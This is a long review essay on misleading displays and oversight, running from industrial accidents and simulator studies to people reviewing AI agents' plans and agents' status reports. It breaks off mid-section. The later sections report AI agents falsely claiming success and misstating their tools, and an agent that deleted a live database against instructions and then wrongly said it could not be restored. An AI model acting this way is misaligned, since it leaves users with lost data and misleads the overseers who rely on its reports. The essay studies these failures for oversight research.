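On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured at least 170. Workers were restarting a unit that included a tower for separating flammable liquids. The tower overfilled, and liquid escaped through its emergency relief valves into a drum, which released it into the open air, where it caught fire.

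EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports early findings from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). A high-level alarm sounded at 3:05 a.m., but from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., the level indicator showed the liquid falling back toward normal. Investigators initially thought the liquid had actually reached 120 feet or more. The CSB's final report put it at 158 feet shortly before the explosion, when the display showed about 8 feet.

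The instrument covered only a short section near the bottom of the tower. It measured the upward push of the liquid on a hanging cylinder, called a displacer. While the cylinder is partly submerged, the push grows as the liquid rises. Once the cylinder is fully submerged, the push depends only on the liquid's density. Heating lowers the density. If it falls by a fifth, a reading of 100% drops to 80%, even if the tower is still filling. The instrument was also miscalibrated.

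The misleading reading lasted nearly six hours. A second high-level alarm failed to sound, and a glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read. The best remaining evidence was that workers were pumping liquid into the tower while a valve on the outlet was closed, so the level had to be rising. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to make this kind of physical constraint visible. But the operators saw the inflow and outflow on separate screens, and the control system did not compare them.

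Some of these faults were known. The CSB stated in its preliminary findings that workers should not have started the tower because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. Earlier startups had repeatedly produced high liquid levels. The display explains only part of the disaster. All the deaths occurred in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and the CSB also blamed cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest in safety.

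### A stopped train that disappeared

At 4:58 p.m. on June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The automatic control system had failed to detect the stopped train (NTSB, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, 2010).

Metro used *track circuits* to locate trains. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through a section of track to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver. If the receiver gets no signal, the system treats the track as occupied. Many faults are therefore safe, because a dead transmitter or a broken wire also makes the track look occupied.

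The circuit near Fort Totten had the opposite fault. Its electronics produced a false signal that resembled the normal one, so the section appeared empty even when a train was there. According to a letter from the NTSB (2010), the control system stopped sending speed commands to the train in that section and failed to send the train behind it commands that would have kept the two apart. The controllers' display used the same track-circuit data, so the stopped train disappeared from it too, and checking the display could not have exposed the fault.

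The circuit had been unreliable for at least five days. Workers had replaced one of its parts on June 17, and the replacement required higher transmitter power, which triggered the existing fault in the electronics. Before the collision, moving trains could pass through the section undetected and reappear in the next one, but the train that stopped there remained undetected.

According to the NTSB findings reposted in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, workers would have found the fault on the day they replaced the part if they had properly tested the track circuit by laying a metal connection across the rails to imitate a train. The transit agency had developed a more thorough test after two near-collisions in 2005, when another track circuit failed to detect stopped trains, but had not adopted it across the system.

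The control system also generated track-circuit alarms, but staff had come to regard them as minor problems that needed no action, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. The NTSB blamed the failed circuit and the transit agency's failure to use the improved test, and cited the transit agency's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. The NTSB also recommended continuous checks of track data that could raise an alert when a train disappeared from the data. This works because a train that enters one section must still be there or have moved to another.

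### Three possible remedies compared

The table shows whether each remedy would have exposed the technical fault, not whether anyone would have noticed the warning or acted on it.

| Accident | Failed link | Independent evidence | Direct sensor | Disagreement alert | Visible "unknown" state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | The warning switch responded before the latches and pins were secure | View port showing the lockpins; crooked vent door in Detroit | Yes, if it sensed the latches and pins themselves | Yes, if it compared the latches with the handle | No, because the false signal looked normal |
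| Therac-25 | The software missed a correction in Tyler and skipped a position check in Yakima | Patients' reactions and burns | Yes, if it measured the beam; better turntable sensing was not enough | Yes, if it compared the beam setting with the turntable | Partly, by marking the overloaded dose reading as unreliable |
| Royal Majesty | The autopilot accepted an estimated position as a satellite position | Loran-C, water depth, buoys and shore lights | Yes, and working instruments were on board | Yes, if it compared GPS with Loran-C | Yes, if it appeared on the main console |
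| Texas City | The liquid rose above the range of the level instrument | Inflow and outflow | Yes, if it covered the full height of the tower | Yes, if it compared the flows with the level | Yes, for any level above the instrument's range |
| Fort Totten | The track circuit accepted a false signal as proof of an empty track | Records from neighboring sections; a test connection across the rails | Yes, if it detected trains by separate means | Yes, if it flagged a train that disappeared between sections | Only if another check first cast doubt on the circuit |

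A disagreement alert could have exposed the fault in every case, but only if designers had known which kinds of evidence could fail together and avoided comparing them. The Royal Majesty had such an alert, but it failed because both positions it compared came from the same compass and speed data. On the DC-10, comparing the warning light with the vent door would have been useless because one handle controlled both.

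An "unknown" state has a different limitation, since a system can report it only when something indicates that the reading may be wrong. The ship's GPS receiver detected that it had lost the satellites, and engineers at Texas City knew the range of the level instrument. But nothing at the DC-10's switch or the Fort Totten receiver indicated that the signal was false.

### What accident reports leave out

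These cases are known because they ended badly. They show that a misleading display can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does. The FAA notes that badly adjusted warning switches were common on DC-10s at the time of the Paris crash. On most flights, the latches had presumably closed properly, so a light that went out too early was still correct. Nobody recorded how many such flights there were, so it is impossible to tell from the accident reports whether the rate was two accidents in 10,000 flights or two in a million.

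The other cases have the same gap. Metro trains passed over the faulty circuit for days without a collision, and the Texas City tower had survived earlier startups with too much liquid. Few records describe someone noticing a false display, checking it and preventing an accident, so it is hard to say how well people usually detect such errors.

Long periods without trouble also affect how people judge a display. The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS service may have persuaded the ship's officers that they no longer needed a second source. Their trust had some basis, but most of that experience came from times when the satellite signal was working, so it gave little evidence of whether they would notice when the signal was lost.

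Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty had seen a radar target almost exactly where he expected the buoy, which seemed to confirm the map. The red lights are easier to see as decisive when the reader already knows that the ship was off course. The report on the Detroit flight does not give the number of other DC-10s that had left with a crooked vent door and landed safely, so it is hard to tell how strong a warning the crooked door was.

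The NTSB allowed for this problem in at least one instance. Less than two hours before the grounding, people on a fishing vessel tried to radio a cruise ship they had seen in an unusual place. Investigators thought it was reasonable for the ship's second officer not to respond, because the calls did not sound urgent and gave a position far from where he thought he was. They were less forgiving about the buoys and lights, which he should have checked whatever the map showed.

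Investigators also depend on testimony from people who may have reasons to protect themselves. The second officer admitted that he had told the captain he saw a buoy when he had not. Several officers said the depth-sounding equipment had been on, but investigators found its recorder switched off. In the Paris accident, the main evidence about how the door felt came from the worker who had closed it.

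Physical tests are more reliable on the narrower question of what the equipment could do. Investigators established without relying on anyone's memory that 120 pounds of force could close the DC-10's handle without engaging the pins. It is harder to know what people would have done with better information. A crew would almost certainly have delayed takeoff for a cargo-door warning light, but the officers on the Royal Majesty missed a correct warning on their GPS receiver for more than a day.

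## Simulator experiments and user studies with wrong or uncertain displays

Investigators can't rerun an accident with a better display, but experimenters can approximate this by giving comparable groups of people different displays, deliberately making some of the information wrong, and measuring the effects.

### Pilots with an unreliable icing aid

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and usually retract the flaps. A pilot who misjudges which surface has stalled will probably make the stall worse.

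*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on sight to detect ice. That doesn't work well at night or for parts of the aircraft they can't see. The researchers were developing software to estimate the effect of the ice from how the aircraft was flying.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested what pilots do when such an estimate is wrong. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a *status display*, which indicated where the ice was. Another had a *command display*, which recommended how to respond. (The command here goes to the pilot, not to a valve as at Three Mile Island.) The third group had no aid.

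Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. In a chart that does not separate the two displays, Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% without the aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more harm when it came from a command display, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

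At these rates, an aid that gave correct advice 70% of the time would lead to an overall stall rate of roughly 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or 39%, which is worse than the 30% for pilots who had no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. The NRC's staff had made a similar comparison for reactor displays, but they assumed a figure for the harm done by a misleading screen, whereas the icing figures come from pilots using one.

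The 83% is still only a guide, because it assumes that pilots would respond to wrong advice in the same way however often it came. They would probably be less suspicious of a more reliable aid, so each error could do more damage.

Command displays probably did more harm because they remove the step of choosing a response. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the tailplane still has to decide what to do, and can compare the reading with how the aircraft feels while doing so. A recommended action saves that time but also removes an opportunity to notice a mismatch.

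Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays in high-risk work unless the aid was perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, were slightly more favorable to command displays and thought they might be better for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall. The general point is reasonable, but a stall is a doubtful example because the wrong recovery can be as dangerous as a late one.

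### When a richer display spreads a sensor error

The pilots' aid reduced many measurements to one answer, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen's ecological interfaces show the measurements together with the physical constraints that connect them. That should help people notice a bad reading. But many of the quantities on such a display are calculated from sensor readings, so one bad reading can also affect several parts of the display.

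St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, added increasing amounts of noise to selected sensors in DURESS III, a simulated plant that heats and moves water. At every noise level, people using the ecological interface reached their targets significantly faster than people using a more conventional one. Their control was also steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

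This is good evidence that ordinary noise doesn't ruin an ecological display. But noise is easier to handle than a steady error like the false reading on the Lion Air aircraft. A noisy reading jumps around, so the operator can see that it is unreliable and average it by eye. The experiment also measured how well people controlled the plant, not whether they could identify a faulty sensor.

An earlier process-control experiment tested diagnosis directly. It compared an ecological interface with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either plenty of sensors or the bare minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological interface and plenty of sensors. When sensors were scarce, performance fell much further with the ecological interface than with the diagram and ended up slightly worse, although that last difference was not statistically significant.

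This could happen in a water tank, for example. Suppose 50 gallons a minute flow in and 30 flow out, so the tank gains 20 gallons a minute. The inflow sensor then develops a fault and reads 40.

| How the display gets the outflow | Inflow shown | Outflow shown | Gain shown | Do the figures balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own sensor | 40 | 30 | 20 | No, 40 − 30 is 10 |
| By subtracting the gain from the inflow | 40 | 20 | 20 | Yes, but both flows are wrong |

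When another sensor is faulty, a separate outflow sensor lets the operator see that the figures don't add up. If the plant doesn't have one, the software has to calculate the outflow by assuming that water is conserved, so the figures always balance. The faulty sensor then produces a second false reading that appears to confirm the first. A plain diagram would have left the outflow blank, which is less helpful on a normal day but shows more accurately what the plant measures.

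The way a display combines readings matters, as does the number of sensors. In another process-control experiment, people noticed sensor failures soonest on a display that did little to integrate related readings, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the display that integrated readings most. A single abnormal reading may therefore stand out better on a simple screen, but people need to see how the readings are related to work out the cause.

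In an air traffic control experiment with a sensor error, sixteen students and staff at an aerospace department supervised software that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. An ecological diagram for each aircraft showed them which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The radar screen showed positions measured from the ground, but the diagrams used positions that the aircraft broadcast.

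In some runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This error moved the aircraft's conflict zone on other aircraft's diagrams and could open a gap that looked safe but wasn't. It also made three of the software's four suggestions wrong. The radar still showed the correct position, so a careful participant could find the fault by matching each conflict zone to an aircraft.

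Half the participants could click on a conflict zone to highlight the aircraft responsible, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. In the more complex traffic, this group diagnosed the fault correctly more often than the other group (p = 0.046). With only eight people in each group and many comparisons, that result is suggestive at best.

The better diagnosis also did not lead to significantly more rejections of wrong advice. Participants often accepted a suggestion because it was a convenient way to take manual control of the aircraft, which they then steered themselves. Others thought the position error made the suggestion inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted it and adjusted it. Participants therefore did not always believe the advice they approved, which matters when a company counts approvals as evidence of human oversight.

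### Displays of the automation's own uncertainty

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether it is right this time. An uncertainty display is meant to help by showing when the automation's confidence is lower than usual.

McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting trust calibration*, tested the idea with the same kind of icing aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

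Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, were concerned that people who think a self-driving system is infallible will misuse it. In their driving study, showing a symbol when the automation was uncertain gave drivers a longer time to collision when the automation failed.

Both experiments support showing uncertainty that the automation can compute, for example from a weak signal, disagreeing sensors, or a situation unlike its training data. The automation can also be wrong when none of these signs is present, and its confidence will then stay high.

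Bragg and colleagues' icing software shows how this could happen. It inferred ice from a loss of performance, but the researchers found that atmospheric waves with wavelengths of 8 to 24 kilometers could push an aircraft down in a way that resembled icing. Differences in how the aircraft responded to its controls might distinguish the two, but the researchers had not yet worked out a method. Software developed without data on such waves could therefore mistake one for ice and report it with high confidence.

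Their accuracy figures had a similar weakness. The software's estimates of icing were excellent in simulation. Further analysis showed that this was mainly because the simulation had an accurate model of the forces on the aircraft's control surfaces, which a real aircraft might not provide. Confidence based on those tests would have been too high, and the software could not have detected this. The team also tried a version without the force measurements, which was less accurate, but large errors were still very rare, at least in the simulator.

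The value of a confidence display depends on how many of its own errors the system can recognize as doubtful. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time, as in the first icing experiment. It shows high confidence for 90% of its correct advice, 20% of the errors it can recognize as doubtful, and 90% of the errors it can't. Apart from the 70%, these figures are made up.

| Share of its errors that the aid can recognize | Chance that high-confidence advice is right |
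|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| Half | 79% |
| None | 70% |

If the aid recognizes none of its errors, the confidence display is as uninformative as a command light. The middle case is more troubling because the display partly works. A pilot would learn from experience that low confidence often means trouble and might reasonably conclude that high confidence means safety. But 79% is below the 83% the icing aid needed to be better than no aid.

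When the automation can't recognize its own error, people need other evidence to detect it. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could get that evidence from the aircraft, since a response that makes the shaking worse is evidence that the diagnosis was wrong, whatever the confidence display shows. Perhaps the changing display made them more willing to believe that evidence. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to adjust their trust in an AI system's advice when the advice conflicts with other sources of information, as well as when the system's performance varies.

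In a thesis on simulated automated driving, Spiessl measured how quickly drivers reacted to the automation's errors, how many they missed, and how often they intervened when nothing was wrong. Counting unnecessary interventions is important because a display can reduce missed errors simply by making people nervous about everything. Drivers found it particularly difficult to detect a slow drift out of the lane, which gave them little to notice. Secondary tasks that required active engagement had the greatest effect on how well drivers recognized errors, while feedback through the steering wheel helped.

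### Rare failures and long experience

Simulators can't easily reproduce the conditions in which many misleading displays cause harm. The 18 pilots who had Sarter and Schroeder's icing aid flew 360 approaches between them. If the aid had failed once in every 10,000 approaches, the chance of seeing even one failure in the experiment would have been less than 4%.

Experimenters therefore make failures common, so participants soon learn that the aid can be wrong. With an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, a pilot can expect about six wrong answers in 20 approaches. If people grow less watchful the longer a system works reliably, as the officers of the Royal Majesty may have done, a short experiment with frequent failures will underestimate how often experienced users miss a rare one.

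The air traffic control researchers tried to make errors seem less frequent by mixing in runs with no advice. But they warned participants beforehand that position errors could occur and demonstrated two during training. That was a sensible way to test diagnosis, although it can't show whether an unwarned controller, three hours into a quiet shift, would have started looking for an error.

Experience doesn't always help when an instrument fails. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, found that training led people to adapt less well than they could have when an instrument on a simulated control panel failed and a redundant one was still available. The operator at Davis-Besse who ignored the acoustic monitor in 1985 may have had the same difficulty. But people who work with a display for years may also learn faults in it that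 a newcomer wouldn't know about.

For these reasons, the comparisons between displays are more useful than the absolute rates. It is believable that wrong commands mislead pilots more than wrong status information does, because both groups flew under the same artificial conditions. The 89% stall rate is not a forecast of what would happen at an airline.

### People reviewing an AI system's plans

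Many AI agents can write out a plan for a person to approve or change before the agent acts. People want this before some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, almost all participants were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched their files still wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it.

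That finding is about what people want. The evidence on whether they would notice a mistake in the preview is less encouraging.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The assistant, which used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into an action on simulated services. The plans were correct for three tasks and imperfect for the other three.

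The researchers split participants into four groups by varying their control over the plan and over its execution. Some could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could check each action before it ran and correct it or replace it with their own, while others only received the result.

Some plans had a flaw that was easy to overlook: the assistant could turn each main step into only one action, so it might lose one if a step contained two. A person could approve a step such as "check the card balance and pay it off" without realizing that the payment might never happen. Such a plan can describe the user's wishes correctly and still be wrong about what the software will do. The tutorial explained the rule, but participants still had to apply it to text that looked complete.

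Participants improved results when they repaired imperfect plans or corrected actions, but their involvement did not make them better at judging when to trust the assistant. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting it when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

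To measure trust in the plans, the researchers had experts rate each plan from 1 to 5 and gave participants credit for trusting a plan only if it scored 5. Someone who trusted a plan with one missing detail, expecting to supply it later, counted as misjudging it, which could make people look more gullible than they were. But the researchers also compared trust in the execution with whether the result was correct, and involvement did not improve that judgment either.

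GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models that agents use in late 2026, so the number of bad plans in this study is weak evidence of how often current products produce them. Reviewing plans may not have become easier to the same extent. A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain could be harder to spot in a well-written plan.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found similar problems in three user studies of a more capable kind of agent, which operates a computer to answer questions. Here, though, participants were checking work the agent had already done. When they were shown a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it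 and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

Saving time is a benefit. The extra confidence is less clearly one, because people became surer of their judgments without making better ones. A list of assumptions may have the same limitation as a confidence display, since an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't identified.

Researchers need plans with known errors to measure how often reviewers miss a bad plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses such plans to study *cognitive forcing functions*, which are prompts or tasks that make people think before they accept an AI system's output. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for writing tasks and introduce specific errors, including missing, unnecessary, illogical and misordered steps. They chose errors that an AI system might plausibly make by misunderstanding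 the task and avoided blatant ones.

All participants saw the same plan and the same finished draft for a given task, which makes comparisons between them fair but also means that changing the plan could not change the draft. They therefore could not learn from the results as people do in ordinary use, where someone who approves a bad plan eventually gets a bad result and may read the next plan more carefully. The types of error also differ in importance. An unnecessary step might only waste time, while a missing one could spoil the work, so a single detection rate would hide these differences.

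*When Should Users Check?* (2025) also examines when an agent should ask for approval. Participants who had to wait until the end of a task to check the agent's work typically went back through its history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. They could avoid this by watching the agent continuously, but then they couldn't do anything else. The paper proposes scheduling checks during the task based on the agent's accuracy and the time needed to check its work, diagnose and correct errors, and redo steps.

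A third factor is how often the reviewer recognizes an error when looking straight at it. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, independently of one another, on a task with 20 steps. With no checking, 64% of tasks will contain at least one error. If a person checks every step but catches only 60% of the errors, about a third of tasks will still contain an error that the person approved, even if they are as alert at the twentieth check as at the first.

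## Field reports and benchmarks on AI agents that misreport the state of their work

People who approve an AI agent's plan usually learn how it went from the agent's own summary. An agent built on a language model acts by writing requests to tools. To send an email, the model writes the name of a mail tool, an address and a message. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns a result, such as "ok", an error message or a list of files. The model reads the result and writes its next request. Eventually it writes a summary for the user, but nothing forces that summary to match the results.

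An agent's summary can stop matching the actual state of its work at three points. In an *unnoticed tool failure*, the tool fails without reporting the failure. A mail tool might return "ok" after queuing a message that never leaves the server. Like a command light, which shows only that a command was sent, this "ok" is little evidence that the message went out. In a *wrong estimate*, the evidence is available, but the agent acts on a false belief because the model misread a result, lost track of it or never requested one. In an *unsupported report*, the summary doesn't match the evidence the agent had, for example by stating that tests passed when none ran.

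*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a mail tool returns a failure notice because the server timed out, and the agent tells the user in its next message that the email went out to everyone. The paper labels this a "state_false_report", meaning an explicit report of success when the environment shows failure. It uses a different label when an agent carries on after an error as if it had not happened. One banking example contains both problems. A request to change a customer's address times out, and the agent goes on to change a rent payment and then reports that the address is up to date.

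The full record of such a run shows that the tool returned an error. It is harder to tell whether the model misread the error or disregarded it, because its report can be the same in both cases.

### Two incidents in July 2025

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that works through typed commands. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out on Windows, asked it to move the contents of a folder of coding experiments into a new folder. According to Gupta's published account, the agent issued a command to create the new folder and proceeded as though the command had worked. Gupta could not find the folder and concluded that the command had failed.

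The agent then ran commands to move the files. If a destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file. Gupta inferred that each file had been given that name and had overwritten the previous one. The agent reported that the move had succeeded, which matched its estimate, but that estimate had been wrong since the first command. Checking the parent folder before the move would have exposed the error.

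The other incident involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs software from written instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was posting about an app he was building with the agent. He reported that it had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent's messages confirmed the deletion but stated that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

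The deletion broke an explicit instruction, and a more accurate status report afterwards would not have undone it. The false statement about the rollback was a separate problem, and was unusual because it was too pessimistic. A user who trusted it might have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation came from the same model as the claim about the rollback, so neither is good evidence without an outside check.

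*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested errors like the one in Gemini CLI. In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to message two employees about their passwords. After it wrote to Mike Chen, its faulty click failed to open the conversation with Mark Johnson. The screen still showed the conversation with Chen, but the agent sent Johnson's information to Chen anyway.

The researchers froze runs at moments like this one and gave each model the same instructions, history and current screen. Another model, o4-mini, judged the next action. When the previous action had not produced the expected change, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on a false picture of the situation in 20.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and two Llama models did so in 56.4%, the highest. The evidence was on the screen each time, so the models could have detected the failure. The rates apply only to moments the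 researchers chose because agents tend to go wrong there, and o4-mini agreed with human graders only about 76% of the time.

### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of what goes wrong outside the laboratory, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, several of them about coding. The posts dated from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers read a sample, drew up categories of failure, and had the language model GPT-5.1 search the rest for passages that fitted them. They counted cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want, and excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent.

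The search found 6,623 such passages in 4,367 posts. In 10.3% of the passages, the agent had misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. In another 3.2%, the agent had misstated the contents or condition of its working environment. In another 3.1%, the agent had made false statements about its tools. For example, one agent connected to Gmail wrote that it could not email anyone. Replit's false statement about the rollback would probably belong in that group.

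These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport their work. Few people post about tasks that went well. If people gave agents ten times as many tasks and reliability didn't change, complaints might grow tenfold while the 10.3% stayed the same.

Each share also depends on how common the other complaints are. Over the 18 months, complaints that agents had departed from instructions or plans fell from 31.4% of the total to 20.7%, so the combined share of all other complaints had to rise, even if agents had not become worse in those areas.

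A more serious difficulty is that users can report only the failures they notice. If an agent falsely says it changed a file, a user who never opens the file won't report the error. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five kinds of failure. The kinds they considered most severe were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, and misreported actions were among them.

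Across all 23 categories of failure, the ranking by Reddit complaints had essentially no relation to the ranking by survey respondents' experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the complaints. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey can't supply precise rates either.

GPT-5.1 also missed some complaints. The researchers set it to avoid false matches, and in 95 posts that people had labeled, it found on average about two-thirds of the examples in each category. The Reddit data are therefore better evidence that a kind of failure happens than of how often it happens. Reddit users who described misreported work often planned to check the agent's output by hand, and one participant had begun reading the record of file changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

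### Success reports without any progress

Researchers can avoid relying on an agent's summary by inspecting what it changed. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 40 assistant tasks involving real calendars, email, notes and files, and scored the final state of those applications. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of the tasks on the first attempt, and MiniMax-M2.7 passed 35%. In 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, a change to one of the applications was missing, incomplete or in the wrong place. That figure doesn't distinguish failures caused by a broken tool from those where the agent never used the tool, and the score doesn't reflect what the agents told their users.

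In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored the agent's final report separately from the state of the world. Their agents worked in simulated houses on tasks such as finding an object, walking up to it or switching it on. At each step the model received one image from the agent's point of view and no message about whether its last action had worked. It had to end the task with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open", which software compared with the state of the simulation. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks.

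| Model | Tasks completed | False reports of success | False successes as a share of uncompleted tasks | Completed tasks with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 650 | 87% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 302 | 43% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 225 | 53% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 165 | 31% | 72 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 49 | 8% | 201 |

The paper's main rates count every kind of false report, including a wrong statement that an object is open or closed. They are 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate is less than half of GPT-5.4's, but Gemini also completed about twice as many tasks, so it had fewer opportunities to report a false success. When it left a task uncompleted, it reported success more often than GPT-5.4 did.

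InternVL3.5-38B made few false reports of success partly because it often made no report. Of the 399 tasks it completed, it ran out of steps on 201 without reporting that it had finished. A user who counted only false claims would consider it the most trustworthy of the five, although a missing report would be nearly as unhelpful as a false claim.

Because the agents received no message when an action failed, some of their false reports could have come from failures they hadn't noticed. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding signals for a blocked path and an object out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of tasks it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points. In many cases where it had made a false report, it now made no report. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited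 much more, completing and correctly reporting an extra 13% of the tasks.

Some of the tasks only required the agent to look at an object and report whether it was on or off, or open or closed, so there was no physical action that could fail. GPT-5.4 finished with the object's state in view in 92.8% of these tasks but reported it correctly in only 72.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 73.6% and 45.6%.

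Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. The model may have badly misjudged the scene, or it may have used "success" as a default way to end the task. The experiment can't distinguish the two. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model for robots, scored zero on the on-or-off and open-or-closed tasks for a different reason. It never used the required words and reported "success" or "fail" instead, so its score doesn't measure whether it recognized the object's state.

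### Two models looking at the same scene

Some systems use one model, the *planner*, to choose the next goal and another, the *actor*, to carry it out. The planner depends on the actor's account of what happened, and the actor depends on the planner's judgment of what is possible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, asked both models to fill in the same short form about the scene, such as where an object was or whether a path was clear, without seeing each other's answers. Software compared the forms and counted a mismatch if any entry differed.

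In one puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far to the right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle impossible to solve. Each decision made sense given the assumed layout, but the planner and the actor assumed different layouts.

The planner and actor disagreed at least once in 85% of the failed runs, but a long run gives them many chances to disagree. When GPT-5.6-sol played both roles, its two copies disagreed at 41.6% of the handoffs. At that rate, even a run with only five handoffs would have a 93% chance of at least one mismatch if the handoffs were independent. A high figure among failed runs would therefore be unsurprising even if the mismatches did no harm.

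Li and colleagues got better evidence by changing what the models knew. They used GPT-5.6-sol as the actor and gave it goals it could not reach. It correctly returned the problem to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When the researchers added the relevant facts about the scene, that rose to 94.5%. Adding irrelevant text or random facts did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from a longer prompt. The actor had failed to report obstacles because its estimate of the scene was wrong.

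In another experiment, the researchers paired GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra and gave both models the true state from the simulator. The mismatch rate dropped from 61.9% to 7.3%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. This is strong evidence that poor knowledge of the scene was limiting the pair's performance. It does not show that disagreement between the models was the main problem, because the true state made each model more accurate as well as reducing their disagreement.

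Many of the mismatches came from errors in reading images. With a written description of the scene, the mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 2.5% for two copies of GPT-5.6-sol, and from 26.5% to 9.6% for two copies of Claude Opus 5. The researchers also pointed out contradictions to the two models and let them discuss the disputed facts. On one set of puzzles, this raised the GPT-5.6 pair's success rate from 38.6% to 54.4%. But comparing the two models' accounts would miss any error that both make, much as the Royal Majesty's alarm missed an error that both of its position estimates shared.

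### Whether another model can catch the error

Companies may hope to have a second model check an agent's record for false reports before a person relies on them. Wang and colleagues tested models in that role on 596 agent records averaging 24 steps each. They made most of the faulty records by planting one to three errors in sound runs, so the results measure how well models spot errors, not how often agents make them.

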